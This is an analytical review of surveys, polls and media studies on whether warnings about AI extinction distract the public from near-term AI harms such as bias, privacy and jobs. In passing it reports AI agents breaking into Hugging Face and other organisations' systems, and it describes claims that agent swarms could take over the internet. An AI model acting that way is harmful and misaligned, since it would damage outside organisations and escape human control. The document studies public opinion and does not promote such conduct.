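Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied people who heard in person the argument that AI could cause human extinction. On 11 March 2026 Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the event.

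The 89 participants chose from seven bands for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which the paper reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look bigger than it was, because the mean rose by only about six percentage points. Fifty-four participants didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down.

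Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but these numbers are too small to show much.

The results can't be generalized to a typical audience, because these people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no control group, one of the two authors was the speaker, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with an argument they had just heard. More importantly for the distraction hypothesis, the survey had no question about near-term harms. It shows that an hour of argument can make some people more worried about extinction, but it doesn't show whether they became less worried about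 anything else.

### Which warnings move people to act

Some campaigners who fear extinction have concluded that they should talk about other things. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, produced the work with the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

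Participants compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition. Having to choose prevents people from calling every message important, and their repeated choices show roughly how much more compelling they find one message than another.

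Jobs had the highest average score, followed closely by children, which had the most consistent results. Existential risk came last overall but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract slightly overstates the result when it calls existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group.

Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one can distort the result. One message, about an AI therapist that left someone unsure what was real, lowered the score for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about average. The three messages about extinction might also have been poor examples. A high score also doesn't guarantee action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom saw them as a reason to get involved in politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

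The authors have an interest in the result, because they want regulation to reduce catastrophic risks. They argue for mobilising people around jobs and children, then steering their anger towards laws on testing, audits and liability that would cover both these concerns and catastrophic risks. The message test supports that strategy. It doesn't directly test the distraction hypothesis, because nobody measured whether reading about extinction made participants care less about jobs. The themes also didn't include bias or privacy.

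But if the ranking is right, people find extinction a very unconvincing reason to act. That makes it less likely that talk of extinction draws them away from campaigns about their jobs or their children, which is one version of the hypothesis.

How campaigners argue for the danger also matters. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal 2024 test on about 500 Americans, the appeal to expert opinion did worst of all the arguments for AI risk. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes a similar failure in focus groups where conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI. In July 2026 the script cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei, which conservatives found unconvincing. By the August sessions the firm had replaced these names with the story of the Hugging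 Face break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

The August script had changed in other ways too, and participants were not randomly assigned to scripts, so the break-in may not explain all of the difference. Still, the most successful order began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then covered the break-in, and only then raised catastrophe. For these audiences, near-term harms seem to have made the later warnings easier to accept. Participants in the July groups also supported the same six policies, including mandatory incident reports and an off switch, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Stix and Maas hoped for this kind of agreement, in which people support a measure for different reasons.

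### Beyond one reader and one sitting

Survey experiments isolate the effect of a text on people who have just read it better than any other evidence about distraction does. Participants are assigned texts at random, so a difference between large groups is unlikely to come from their politics or age. But most versions of the distraction hypothesis aren't about a person's opinion a few minutes after reading.

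Hoes and Gilardi's Zurich study compared people who read about extinction with people who read nothing. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may take the place of a story about bias, and readers then miss what they would have learned about bias. The comparison can't measure that loss or how editors choose between the two stories.

Participants could also give every danger the highest rating, whereas a legislator with time for one AI bill has to leave something out. Suppose that voters' concern about biased lending stays at seven out of ten while their concern about extinction rises from four to eight. Voters care as much about lending as before, but a politician who responds to their biggest worry will now drop the lending bill. Near-term harms still ranked above extinction in the Zurich experiments on likelihood and capability, so this didn't happen there, but it could after a much larger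 change in opinion. An experiment could get closer to the legislator's choice by showing half the participants a text on extinction and then asking everyone to divide a fixed budget among different harms.

Officials and funders may not behave like online volunteers. A foundation's director can remain as concerned about bias as before and still move a grant to safety research because other foundations have done so. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly concludes that the Zurich results count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts these results with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

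Repetition is harder still to study. A person who follows the news may see hundreds of warnings over several years, and the effects could build up, fade between stories or give way to boredom. Hou and colleagues caution that an effect too small to detect in their sample might matter if it reached a very large population. All of these experiments ended before Coxon's warning spread in September 2026. Many people in the Zurich samples probably considered the danger they read about remote. Someone who now believes that AI could kill everyone by 2030 might find it much harder to keep caring about an unfair loan decision, but we can't tell from the 2024 results whether that is so.

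## What opinion polls and expert surveys show

Opinion polls cover the period since the Zurich experiments, including the warnings of September 2026. They can't show what caused a change in opinion, but if talk of extinction has distracted the public, concern about near-term harms should have fallen as fear of extinction rose. In the United States, where most of these polls come from, concern about near-term harms mostly held steady or rose.

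### Surveys that cover both kinds of concern

YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) surveyed 2,177 American citizens between 18 February and 1 March. It found that 41% were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth". More were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation (84%), personal privacy (83%), the job market (62%) and discrimination (57%). The questions were about technology in general, so the 41% could include people who were thinking of nuclear weapons.

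A month later, between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov asked 1,099 people about AI specifically. This time 45% were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. On near-term harms, 81% were concerned about deepfakes, 81% about privacy, 76% about jobs and 65% about AI reinforcing societal biases. The shares who were very concerned differed more: 63% for deepfakes, 37% for biases and 18% for the end of the human race.

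The gap therefore depends on which near-term harm we choose. Extinction is 36 points behind privacy but only 20 behind bias, which had the lowest total of the 15 other harms on YouGov's list.

*What's scaring people about AI?*, an article by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, reports an October 2025 study of 403 Americans. Participants read descriptions of 16 concerns in random order and rated each from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams, authoritarian control, and job losses. Bias and discrimination ranked tenth, and superintelligence ranked thirteenth.

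These ranks make the differences look larger than they are. Apart from the top three and the suffering of AI systems, which came last, the average ratings were close together and many of their margins of error overlapped, so the study is weak evidence that people worry more about bias than about superintelligence. Its list also left out privacy, and the seventh item, people ceding more and more control to AI, doesn't clearly belong to either kind of concern.

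A higher rating also doesn't mean that people want governments to deal with that harm first. Someone who is certain that deepfakes will spread and puts the chance of extinction at 1% might reasonably be very concerned about deepfakes and only somewhat concerned about extinction. They could still accept the expected-value argument and want more money spent on preventing extinction. These surveys measure worry, which probably reflects how likely and familiar a harm seems as well as how bad it would be.

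### The polls of September 2026

Pollsters asked about extinction again within days of Coxon's warning. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* gets its figure by adding the three groups together. That count is generous, because someone who calls a risk moderate may not fear it. Without that group, the total is 37%.

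CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI development completely.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

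That last question separates dangers by who is to blame, not by how soon they will arrive or how bad they will be, so the result doesn't show that respondents put near-term harms ahead of superintelligence. A terrorist who used AI to design a deadly virus would be a human misusing AI, and might cause an existential catastrophe. Autonomous agents have also already caused a near-term harm, the break-in at Hugging Face.

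Quinnipiac's 73% also can't show how much the September warnings changed opinion, because no earlier poll here used the same wording. Quinnipiac did repeat one question, and in September 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This hints that people can hear a great deal about extinction without changing their minds about how AI affects them day to day.

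### Whether concern about near-term harms fell

The best test of whether attention to superintelligence risk distracts people from near-term harms is a set of questions that YouGov has repeated in the same words. The table compares its spring 2026 survey with its survey of 1,132 people from 5 to 7 March 2025.

| Possible result of AI | Very or somewhat concerned, 2025 | Very or somewhat concerned, 2026 | Very concerned, 2025 | Very concerned, 2026 |
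|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the human race | 37% | 45% | 14% | 18% |
| Misleading deepfakes | 85% | 81% | 58% | 63% |
| Erosion of privacy | 83% | 81% | 53% | 54% |
| Replacement of jobs | 77% | 76% | 48% | 45% |
| Worse mental health problems | 65% | 72% | 33% | 43% |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 64% | 65% | 35% | 37% |

Each survey has a margin of error of about four points, and slightly more for the near-term harms in 2026, because each person that year rated only ten of the 15. The eight-point rise in concern about extinction is therefore probably real, while most of the other changes in the table could be due to chance. Averaged over the 15 near-term harms, the share of people who were very or somewhat concerned barely changed, but the share who were very concerned rose by four points, as it did for extinction.

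The average for strong concern is the more useful of the two, because when 85% of people are already concerned about deepfakes, that share can't rise much, but those people can still become more worried. Strong concern rose for 13 of the 15 harms. It fell by three points for jobs and one point for crime.

A mid-2025 survey briefly seemed more favorable to the distraction hypothesis. In late June, YouGov (2025) found that concern about extinction had risen to 43%, from 37% in March. Only 31% of American workers then expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry, down from 48% in August 2024. But by spring 2026 that share had risen to 41%, even though concern about extinction had also risen slightly. Workers' concern about losing their own jobs or hours has hardly changed, from 35% in July 2023 to 36% in spring 2026.

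Other pollsters have found growing pessimism about jobs in general. In a Pew survey conducted from 22 to 28 June, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024 (Pew Research Center, *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI*, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a faster rise, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. On privacy, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% expected it to become more secure. These answers are predictions, and someone could expect fewer jobs without being very troubled, but they give no sign that the public has stopped noticing near-term harms.

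The change in opinion among liberals is a better test of whether fear of extinction crowds out concern about near-term harms. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals but has barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. If fear of extinction does crowd out other worries, liberals should have become less concerned about near-term harms over the same period, or at least less concerned than conservatives.

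The opposite seems to have happened, as the side of politics that became more afraid of extinction also became more worried about jobs and the environment. Pew found that the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 58% to 75% between 2024 and 2026, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 68%. Common Dreams cites an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. The groups don't match exactly, because the rise in fear of extinction was among liberals and not all Democrats are liberals.

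One explanation, which also fits the Zurich results, is that people who become more negative about AI in general worry more about all its risks. The two kinds of concern could then rise together without either causing the other.

The polls don't rule out a weaker form of distraction. Concern about bias rose by one point in a year when concern about mental health rose by seven, and it might have risen further without the talk of extinction. Because YouGov surveyed different people each time, its polls also can't show whether some people lost interest in bias while others became interested.

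### How the question changes the answer

Campaigners can find polls to support very different claims about how many people fear extinction from AI. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52% of registered voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll for the magazine The Argument in which 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. In August 2025, YouGov gave 1,128 people a list of possible causes of human extinction and let them pick up to three, and only 16% picked AI.

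| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Fox News, February–March 2026 | Concern that AI will eventually take control of humans | 52% extremely or very concerned |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
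| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% thought it likely |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Up to three likeliest causes of human extinction | 16% picked AI |

Some of the variation comes from when the polls were taken. Quinnipiac's was the only one in the table taken after the September warnings. The questions also differ in at least three ways.

The survey questions describe different outcomes, since losing control to AI would not necessarily kill anyone. "Could potentially threaten" is also a much weaker claim than "will cause the end", and it is easy to be somewhat concerned about a mere possibility.

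The answer options matter too. Fox offered voters "extremely", "very", "not very" and "not at all" concerned, but not "somewhat", so people with moderate worries had to choose between "very" and "not very". If most chose "very", the 52% would include many people whom YouGov would have counted as somewhat concerned.

Picking three risks from a list also forces people to leave others out. Only 16% picked AI from YouGov's list, but two months earlier 43% had told the same company that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid. The list also altered the political pattern. Democrats picked AI slightly less often than Republicans (12% against 18%), but 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Democrats may have feared AI just as much but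 run out of choices.

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 and asked those who thought AI's risks to society were high to explain why in their own words, which avoids suggesting answers to them. The most common reason, given by 27% of this group, was that AI would erode human abilities and people's connections with one another. This worry is distinct from both bias and extinction, and it has had little part in the debate between AI ethics and AI safety.

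Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters comes closest to measuring political priorities. Only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but did not put it in their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. Some may not have meant their answer very seriously. Others may have thought that voting would make no difference, or that extinction was a long way off.

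This result means that people who put superintelligence first can't assume that the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll would vote for a ban. But a fear that so rarely affects what voters consider important is also unlikely to have distracted them from other AI harms. In early June, before the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's warning, there was very little political attention to divide among AI issues.

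Respondents agreed more about safety rules. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. The question didn't specify what the standards should cover, so support could shrink once a legislature had to decide what to test.

### Party, age and country

In 2023, Pew found that 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2026, Democrats were the more concerned party, at 56% compared with 49% of Republicans. Most of the change was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern among moderates in both parties hardly changed.

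Both kinds of concern are found among Democrats and Republicans, but the gap between the parties is wider for some near-term harms. In YouGov's February survey about technology, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about the end of the human race. The figures were 70% and 44% for discrimination, and 75% and 39% for the environment. A campaign about bias will therefore start with an audience more divided by party than a campaign about extinction. Large majorities of the public as a whole were concerned about privacy and misinformation.

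The September polls give different impressions of how partisan the subject has become. CBS News found that views did not closely follow party or age. Days later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Both findings could be right if the parties agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about how dangerous. In Politico's poll, 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 26% of Harris voters saw a significant risk, compared with 17% of Trump voters.

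In YouGov's spring survey, concern about extinction varied little with age, from 43% among adults under 45 to 48% among people aged 45 to 64. Attitudes to other effects of AI varied more. Among people over 65, most of whom have stopped working, 61% were very concerned about AI replacing jobs, compared with 31% of those aged 30 to 44. These groups are small, so the exact figures are unreliable. But Gottfried and colleagues found that young people were the most pessimistic about AI's overall effect on society, with 48% of adults under 30 expecting it to be negative, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over.

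Results from American polls, including the absence of any visible distraction, may not hold elsewhere, because concern about AI varies widely between countries. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited. The share was about half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, but only 16% in South Korea. Pew's question doesn't separate concern about bias from concern about extinction, so it can't show whether South Koreans worry less about one or both. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry grew in Britain after the September warnings.

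### What AI researchers think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the best-known survey of AI researchers. It questioned 2,778 people in autumn 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median respondent put the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, at 5%. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

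Wording affected the experts as well. Some were asked a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans being unable to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. The two figures can't both be right, because the narrower outcome is only one of the ways the broader one could happen. Perhaps naming a cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Since the figure doubled when the question described a smaller set of disasters, it is a rough indication of opinion and not an estimate to use in an expected-value calculation.

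The researchers, like the public, were most worried about misinformation. When Grace and her colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, 86% said that AI spreading false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The share was 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and 71% for AI worsening economic inequality. The researchers whose answers produced the much-quoted 5% thus also took near-term harms very seriously. However, only about 15% of those contacted took part, and researchers with strong views about AI's future may have been more willing to answer.

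In a 2024 Pew survey of about 1,000 American AI experts, 39% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 64% of the public. In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about AI making biased decisions. Knowing more about the technology seems to have reassured the experts about jobs but not about bias, although their own secure, well-paid work could also explain why fewer of them expected job losses.

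For a 2025 paper, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree about existential risk. They fell roughly into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. An AI expert who gives a low estimate of the risk may therefore never have considered that argument, although the sample is too small to establish how common this is.

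All three surveys took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Researchers' forecasts of superintelligence have changed since then, and their opinions may have changed as much.

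## What the news has covered

The distraction hypothesis claims, in part, that news stories about extinction take space from stories about bias or privacy. Researchers who measured news coverage of AI risk up to late 2024 found that extinction was a small part of it. The warnings of September 2026 may have changed that, but nobody seems to have published a count of the stories that followed.

### Which risks the news reported from 2022 to 2024

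Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied English-language articles published online in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched a news database for 40 terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "deepfake" and "facial recognition". Many pages had disappeared or were behind paywalls, so they could retrieve only 31,252 articles, less than a fifth of those they wanted.

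OpenAI's GPT-4o did most of the sorting. It picked out the articles that described an effect of AI, summarised each negative effect in a sentence, and put each sentence into one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. When the researchers sorted 300 of the sentences by hand, GPT-4o's choices closely matched theirs.

The process left 12,385 articles that described at least one negative effect. The second column of the table pools all six countries.

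| Risk category | Share of articles | Highest country | Lowest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36% | South Africa, 45% | Israel, 25% |
| Malicious use | 33% | Australia, 39% | United States, 31% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | Israel, 26% | India, 16% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19% | Israel, 21% | Australia, 14% |
| Misinformation | 19% | Australia, 22% | Israel, 15% |
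| Privacy and security | 15% | Israel, 19% | United States, 14% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 9% | United Kingdom, 11% | Israel, 6% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can describe several risks. The American figures are based on almost 8,000 articles, but the Israeli and South African figures are based on fewer than 300 each. The differences between countries on privacy could be due to chance. Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider supplied more articles than any other American outlets, which may help explain why economic harm ranked first.

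The 19% for system safety includes AI that pursues its own goals, but also chatbots that make mistakes and systems whose decisions nobody can explain, so it doesn't measure how often the news discussed loss of control. In the researchers' American examples, left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable systems, while right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction.

Discrimination also meant different things to different outlets. It appeared in 36% of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 25% from left-leaning ones. The right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, or that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives, which is not the kind of discrimination *Gender Shades* describes. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested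 after a false facial recognition match. About a quarter of the right-leaning articles came from a single site, NewsBusters, which exists to accuse the media of liberal bias. Right-leaning outlets also gave more attention than left-leaning ones to malicious use (43% against 36%) and less to socioeconomic and environmental harm (26% against 37%).

The same three researchers counted existential risk separately in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers 16,312 articles from 27 countries. They used the same database and period, so the two studies are not independent. This time two of them labelled 1,060 negative effects by hand, using an existing list of AI risks and adding categories where none fitted. GPT-4o labelled the rest. The researchers kept only the six broad categories in which GPT-4o had found at least 70% of the hand-labelled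 examples.

| Risk category | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as hate speech and sexual images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The legal and rights-related category includes privacy, which appeared in 13.6% of all the articles, and discrimination, in 13.0%. Each appeared in nearly twice as many articles as existential risk. The discrimination figure is lower than in the six-country study mainly because that study counted discrimination and toxic content together.

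The 7.2% may be slightly too high. In the hand-labelled sample, GPT-4o found about 36 of the 38 existential risks, but it also wrongly put about 12 other effects in the category. If it made mistakes at the same rate throughout, the true share is closer to 6%. The published instructions define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because someone pasted in the wrong definition, but GPT-4o seems to have relied on the category's name instead, since it found nearly all the existential risks in the sample.

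Existential risk had its largest share of coverage in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and its smallest in Africa. In North America, its share was 6.7%. Across all regions, it appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones. For environmental harm, the figures were 0.7% and 2.4%, respectively. Both are very small, considering how prominent data centres had become among critics' examples by 2026.

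The period includes the pause letter, the one-sentence statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit, so these results make it unlikely that extinction took over the news about AI's dangers. They don't rule out a smaller effect, because both studies pool nearly three years of articles, and a few weeks in 2023 when extinction dominated would barely change the average. Neither study shows whether stories about bias became rarer in those weeks.

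### Warnings after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. The average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842. Some of that rise may be because the researchers found the articles through Google's search engine, which favors recent pages.

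They then used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes. A sentence in which artists warn against AI-generated images, for example, gets the label "Warning". After ChatGPT's release, this label's share of all labels roughly tripled. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose less, from 38% to 45%.

Two of the researchers also read 400 of the sentences related to danger, half from before the release and half from after. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. In the rest of the earlier sentences, it was often neutral or even protective. Mentions of vague or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

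The study gives little sign that vague mentions of "AI risk" referred to extinction. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of the darker tone to near-term harms such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, a term journalists often use for a future AI that matches or surpasses people, stayed at about 1.9%. But the number of these articles rose from 15 to 100 because there was so much more coverage of AI overall, so someone who read the news in general would have met the idea much more often.

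### A test of distraction in 2023

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher tested the distraction hypothesis more directly. They compared attention to near-term harms before and after that spring, when the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction all made news. If the hypothesis was right, people working on near-term harms should have lost attention, money or influence.

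Public interest in AI ethics mostly hadn't fallen. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after the spring than before it, as were searches for most of the ethics advocates and organisations the researcher checked, though searches for Bender and the Alan Turing Institute fell slightly. Advocates also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and three of them, including Bender, had a jump in followers around the time of the warnings.

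Funding for work on near-term harms also held up. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It also gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. On policy, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The Bletchley summit was an exception. Three of its four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to extinction, which the researcher counted as weak evidence that extinction risk distracts from near-term harms.

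Nobody can observe what would have happened without the extinction warnings, and ChatGPT had made everything to do with AI more popular. Suppose that searches for "algorithmic bias" rose from 100 a day to 150. The warnings helped if searches would otherwise have risen to 130 and did harm if they would have risen to 180, but the search data would be the same in both cases.

The researcher tried to correct for this with a statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI. In the model, greater interest in extinction was associated with slightly more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and slightly less in copyright, with no clear effect for most subjects. The researcher named copyright as the only harm that may have lost attention, but the estimate for "AI ethics" was also slightly below zero, by more than chance would easily explain. The model also assumes that nothing else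 affected both kinds of interest. A Senate hearing on all of AI's dangers, for example, could lead people to look up both extinction and bias, which would make it look as if interest in one had raised interest in the other.

Grants are also slow, so a foundation that announced one in August may have nearly decided on it before the warnings. The researcher, who works closer to the safety side than to the ethics side, admitted that each piece of evidence was weak. Together the pieces are good evidence against a sudden collapse in support for work on near-term harms, but they can't rule out slower growth in that support.

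### September 2026

The next wave of warnings began with Jacob Coxon. On 9 September 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported Coxon's resignation in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI share human aims, had already replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes his claim that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was describing his colleagues' beliefs and gave no probability. Hubinger put the probability at more than 10%, but over the next ten years rather than by 2030. Readers who see the two claims together could easily mistake them for a single,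 more alarming forecast.

Some reporters asked about Coxon's motives and experience. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left before he was entitled to any shares, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he was worried about what companies would do as the pressure to win grew.

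That qualification makes his accusation of recklessness much milder, but many readers never saw it. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, from Turkey, and Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, from Croatia, consist almost entirely of translated passages from his posts. Neither quotes anyone who disagrees with him. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, from the Polish radio station RMF FM, does add a second person's view, but it is that of another insider, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, who had just called for a coordinated slowdown.

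Many reports mentioned as background the incidents that summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. The story then grew as more insiders spoke. Associated Press' *New Warnings About the Risks of AI to Humanity* (14 September 2026) opens with a "long-running debate" that the warnings had revived, then reports Amodei's claim that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within six months to a year.

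Commentators mostly accepted that the danger was real. Kommersant's *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества»*, a Russian review of the world's press, describes a Der Spiegel columnist who would have dismissed such warnings as publicity six months earlier but now thought the fear justified. A writer in The Times of London suspected technology executives of self-interest, but worried that researchers understood less and less about how their systems worked. The Wall Street Journal treated the employees' alarm as evidence in itself that the risks could be colossal. Their alarm is good evidence that they were sincere, but they could still be wrong.

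Media critics were less impressed by the coverage. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the technology industry of having "convinced the press to hyperventilate". He thought that the rushed adoption of unfinished AI could well kill people on a large scale, and that journalists had mostly missed this. Linehan (2026), in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained more mildly that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

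### Who counts as an expert

The Prospect essay describes Coxon as a junior researcher and says that, although many columns discussed him and Hubinger, hardly anyone asked what qualified them to predict the end of humanity. Journalists assumed that the people who make the technology know best. Bender's related complaint about the "sceptics box" is that people who doubt the industry's claims appear, if at all, as a token dissenting voice.

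Ryazanov and colleagues cite research on 30 years of American and British news in which the ten most-cited AI scholars received 70% of the space given to such experts. Only 6% of the experts were women, and journalists favoured people from industry over academics. After ChatGPT's release, references to people in leadership positions grew by about 70% as a share of what the articles described. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the media researcher Felix Simon says that reporters still tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny.

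Whether that is a mistake depends on the claim. Coxon was well placed to say what his colleagues believed and how quickly models were improving. He learned much less from training models about whether an army, a government or a power company could stop one that escaped. People who study networks are at least as qualified as the head of an AI company to judge whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

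The Guardian put that question to some of them while checking six claims about AI. According to MK's *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026), a Russian summary, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward replied that the internet is too varied for one piece of hostile software to survive everywhere, and that traffic tends to be rerouted around damage. Gary Marcus doubted that anyone but a state could disable Google, Amazon or Cloudflare for long. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that figures like Hubinger's estimate were unscientific because nobody could prove or disprove them. A source familiar with Anthropic's thinking also conceded that the exact odds were probably unknowable. The Guardian's check is much more useful to readers than a presenter's astonishment, but it came about a month after Coxon's posts.

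If journalists should ask what qualifies Coxon to forecast extinction, they should also ask what qualifies sceptics to rule it out. In November, Common Dreams reported a warning about superintelligence from Meta's chief AI officer and quoted one scientist who flatly denied that superintelligence was coming, the cosmologist and particle physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein. Bender is an authority on language and on what language models do with it, but that doesn't make her an authority on water use or hospital care.

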